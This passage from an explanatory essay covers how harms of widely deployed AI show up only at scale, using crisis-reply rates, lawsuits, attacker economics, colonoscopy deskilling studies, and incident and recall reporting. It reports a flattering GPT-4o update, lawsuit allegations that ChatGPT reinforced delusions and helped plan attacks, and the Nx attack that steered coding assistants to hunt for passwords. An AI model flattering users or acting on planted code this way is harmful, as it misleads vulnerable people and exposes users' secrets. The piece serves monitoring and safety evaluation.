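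These figures measure how many distressed people use ChatGPT, not how many it harms. Many of them would have been in crisis anyway, and some may have got a reply that helped. The chatbot causes harm only if it responds badly and the response makes things worse.

Suppose an AI system responds badly to one in 20 of the users who show signs of suicidal planning. That is about one user in 13,000 each week, so a developer would need about 40,000 users to have a 95% chance of at least one such case in a week. With 800 million users, there would be 60,000 cases a week.

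The one-in-20 figure is made up, because OpenAI hasn't published the real rate for ordinary use. It did estimate that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm. If so, the earlier version, which was already public, had been giving such replies nearly three times as often. The replies are also hard to judge. Clinicians rating the same reply agreed on whether it was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

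Researchers would have to compare people who got bad replies with similar users who got better ones to learn whether the bad replies make people worse. A developer rolling out a safer version over several days could choose at random who gets it first, then compare how often each group shows signs of crisis. This wouldn't delay the safer version for anyone, as long as the rollout took no longer than it would have anyway. The comparison still wouldn't show what happened to people who stopped using the chatbot.

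OpenAI acknowledges that even the prevalence figures are uncertain. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users will flag about 0.16% of all users, more than twice the true share. A slightly stricter definition could also halve the published figure without any change in the users.

Long use is also difficult to test, because some harms may take longer to appear than a preview lasts. If each reply has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmful, a conversation with ten replies has about a 1% chance of including a harmful one, and a person who receives a thousand replies has a 63% chance of seeing at least one. The chance per reply may also rise during a conversation, since the model responds to everything that came before. OpenAI now tests its models on hard, long conversations and reports that the latest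 ones responded reliably in more than 95% of them. But a four-week preview can't include anyone who has confided in the model every day for a year, however many people take part. A model that flatters its users, as the GPT-4o update did, may do most of its damage over about that long.

Courts are now considering some of these harms. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violent attacks. Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private suits. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no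 system can be perfect, and that it will keep working with experts on further safeguards. It also wants states to make rules for the whole industry, not just one company.

The lawsuits can't show how common the harm is, because lawyers choose the worst cases and nobody counts the conversations that went well. The suits may be more useful for obtaining OpenAI's internal records. A court could also decide that OpenAI misled its customers about safety without determining how many people the chatbot harmed.

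### Why attackers wait for the users

The number of attacks on a system tends to grow faster than the number of users. An attacker usually pays most of the cost once, in working out the attack, and can then repeat it cheaply against every copy. The expected profit is roughly

N × s × v − C

where N is the number of users the attacker can reach, s the share of attempts that succeed, v the gain from each victim and C the cost of developing the attack.

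Suppose an attack costs $50,000 to develop, works on one user in a thousand and brings in $100 each time. Against a preview with 1,000 users it would earn $100, so it would not be worth developing. It would break even at 500,000 users and bring in $10 million at 100 million. Even if the developer made the attack ten times less likely to succeed, it would still bring in $1 million from 100 million users. A safeguard that is more than strong enough for a pilot can therefore become too weak as the number of users grows.

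In August 2025, for example, attackers slipped malicious code into Nx, a popular set of programming tools. If a computer had an AI coding assistant installed, the code used the assistant to search for passwords and other secrets. This method made sense only because so many programmers had such assistants.

Some attackers want to misuse the system itself rather than rob its users, and their number also grows as more people use it. If one user in 100,000 wants help with a serious crime, a preview with 1,000 users has about a 1% chance of including one. At that rate, a service with 800 million users would have 8,000, and they can share the tricks they find. More people also look for weaknesses after a release. Outside researchers, for example, got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within three days.

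The number of users matters less when each target is very valuable. Claude Mythos Preview had few users, yet a private group gained unauthorized access to it on the day Anthropic announced it. A developer should therefore estimate how much a successful attack would be worth to an attacker at the next stage, and pay testers to put in as much effort as that sum would justify.

### Whether doctors lose skill

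Polish researchers Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found a possible sign of lost skill among 19 experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which a camera examines the bowel. In late 2021, four clinics introduced software that marks possible polyps on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software arrived with 648 that the same doctors performed without it in the three months after.

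The main measure was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a cancer or an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the software's help may become less focused without it.

The drop in adenoma detection is unlikely to be chance alone, but the software may not have caused it. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled. The new mix of patients may have had fewer adenomas, and busier doctors may have hurried. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent looking.

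Doctors also found adenomas in fewer colonoscopies with the software on (25.3%) than they had before it was introduced (28.4%), though the difference is small enough to be chance. In randomised trials, this kind of software has raised detection by about eight percentage points. Lost skill alone doesn't easily explain why doctors did no better with the software than they once did without it, so something else had probably changed as well.

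The effect was also larger among the five women in the group of 19 doctors, whose adenoma detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, than among the 14 men, whose rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients, two thirds of them seen by the five women. With so few doctors, one or two unusual ones could make a large difference.

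A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used such software, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but this rise almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the doctors, some of whom did far fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

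| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When researchers measured unassisted skill | While doctors still used the software on other days | After doctors had stopped using it |
| Odds of a detection, compared with before | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.95 (0.82–1.11) |

The Norwegian trial makes a lasting loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely, though it counted polyps by size and the Polish study counted adenomas. Both results could be right. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may look less carefully while they have the software most days and recover once it is gone. Or the experienced Norwegian doctors may never have relied on the software, since they found no more polyps with it than without. Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection also held steady. A September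 2026 review, *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, reasonably calls the evidence inconsistent.

If the Polish explanation is correct, trials of the software could overstate its benefit. In the months after the software arrived, doctors did better with it than without it, 25.3% against 22.4%. A researcher who had data from only those months would call this a benefit of about three percentage points, but part of the gap might exist only because the comparison group had got worse.

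A hospital can check for the effect by recording detection rates for several months before it introduces the software, then turning the software off on random days afterward. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 25.4%, it would need about 3,400 unassisted colonoscopies in each period, so most hospitals would have to pool their results. They also have to start early, because nobody can measure how well doctors did before the software once they are all using it.

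### Why reports miss failures

After a release, regulators depend heavily on reports of things that went wrong. The number of reports they get is

reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures that someone reports

A regulator usually knows only how many reports it has received. If reports about a device rise from 20 to 60 in a year, the device may have become three times as dangerous, three times as many hospitals may be using it, or a news story may have prompted more doctors to report problems.

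Federal crash reports can't be used to calculate crash rates for most robotaxi companies, because those companies don't publish their driverless mileage. The reports also cover only crashes, so they would miss a car that blocked an ambulance without hitting anything, as could happen during San Francisco's power cut.

California collects data on long stops, but companies can ask the state to keep it confidential. At a hearing in January, Waymo declined to give the number of stalled cars, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported. Waymo released the total three weeks later. By mid-February the city still didn't have the times and places of the stops, which it needs to plan ambulance routes. Waymo argues that a raw count misleads because many stops are harmless and an expert would have to review each one to know, but that is a good reason to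 publish more detail.

Neither Waymo nor SFMTA had a complete record of that evening. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars. SFMTA found at least four involving driverless cars and thinks others went unreported because its staff had more urgent work.

Checking a company's log against an outside list can also give a rough estimate of the total number of incidents. If the company logged 40 incidents, including 12 of the 30 that a city recorded, it probably logged about 40% of all incidents, so there were about 100. The method assumes that the two lists are independent. A dramatic incident is likely to be on both, so the true total is usually higher than the estimate.

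Faults in medical software can be hard to notice. If software misses a small tumour, the scan looks normal, and the doctor may learn of the mistake two years later or never. In the United States, manufacturers must report certain problems to an FDA database, but doctors can choose whether to report them. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched that database and the safety notices of 18 European countries for 903 AI devices. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no entry in either source.

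The reports are still worth reading, because manufacturers recalled 27% of the devices with an entry and 3% of those without. But part of that link is circular, because the European notices are themselves announcements that a manufacturer is correcting something.

An AI laboratory has a big advantage here because it can keep a record of every conversation with a model on its own servers. It can count uses and search for failures that no user reported. But it usually can't see what people did after closing the app, and outsiders depend on what it chooses to publish. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones because its definitions will change. When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, the developer has no record of their conversations.

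### Recalls and missing clinical studies

Recalls come more slowly but are stronger evidence of a problem, because somebody has investigated and decided that the product needs correcting. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) searched the FDA's recall records up to November 2024 for 950 AI devices that the agency had cleared. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement led to 109 of the recalls.

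Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance. That share may overstate the early risk, because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Adjusting for this, Lee and colleagues estimate that manufacturers recall about 3.4% of devices in the first year, about 1.5% a year over the next two, and less than 1% a year after that. The risk still seems highest early on, when hospitals have the least experience with the device.

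Nearly all the devices reached the market through 510(k), a route in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route doesn't require a forward-looking study on patients. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, which Lee and colleagues think may reflect pressure from investors to launch quickly. Another possible explanation is that large companies sell more units, so more people can notice a fault.

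The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers. Ren and colleagues later found the same pattern in the raw figures, with manufacturers recalling 7.8% of devices that had no clinical study and 2.6% of those that had one. The difference shrank considerably when they adjusted for other device features. For a typical device with no reported problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year if it had no clinical study and 3.7% if it had one, and the uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the difference. One likely reason the difference shrank is that manufacturers recalled 12% of products that combine software with hardware but 2% of stand-alone software.

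The link between missing studies and recalls is plausible but not settled. Neither analysis can show that a study would have prevented a particular recall. A hospital should still ask for a study, or run its own silent trial, because a recall helps patients only after someone has noticed the fault.

### What good monitoring records

A developer should record how much people use each version of the system and under what conditions, so that it can convert failure counts into rates. Each kind of failure that appears only after wide deployment also needs its own measurement and something to compare it with.

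| Failure | What to record | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Many copies failing together | Time, place and length of each stop, and how long requests for help wait | The most requests that staff can answer |
| Harm to rare users | Bad replies in a random sample of conversations, by length of conversation | The previous version of the model |
| Loss of skill | Results on days when the system is off | Results from before it arrived |
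| Attacks | Successful attacks, both real and staged by the developer's own testers | The share of staged attacks that monitors caught |

The random sample matters because a laboratory that reads only the conversations its detector flags won't find out what the detector misses. Staged attacks also help with this. If the monitors catch 30 of 40 staged attacks, the developer can roughly estimate what share of real attacks they miss, though a real attacker may be better at hiding.

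Somebody outside the company should hold a second set of records. Hospitals, school districts and fire departments already keep their own, and they could agree on a common form that takes a minute to fill in. They should also ask for the developer's data early, because San Francisco has found that robotaxi companies cooperate best with the city while waiting for a permit decision.
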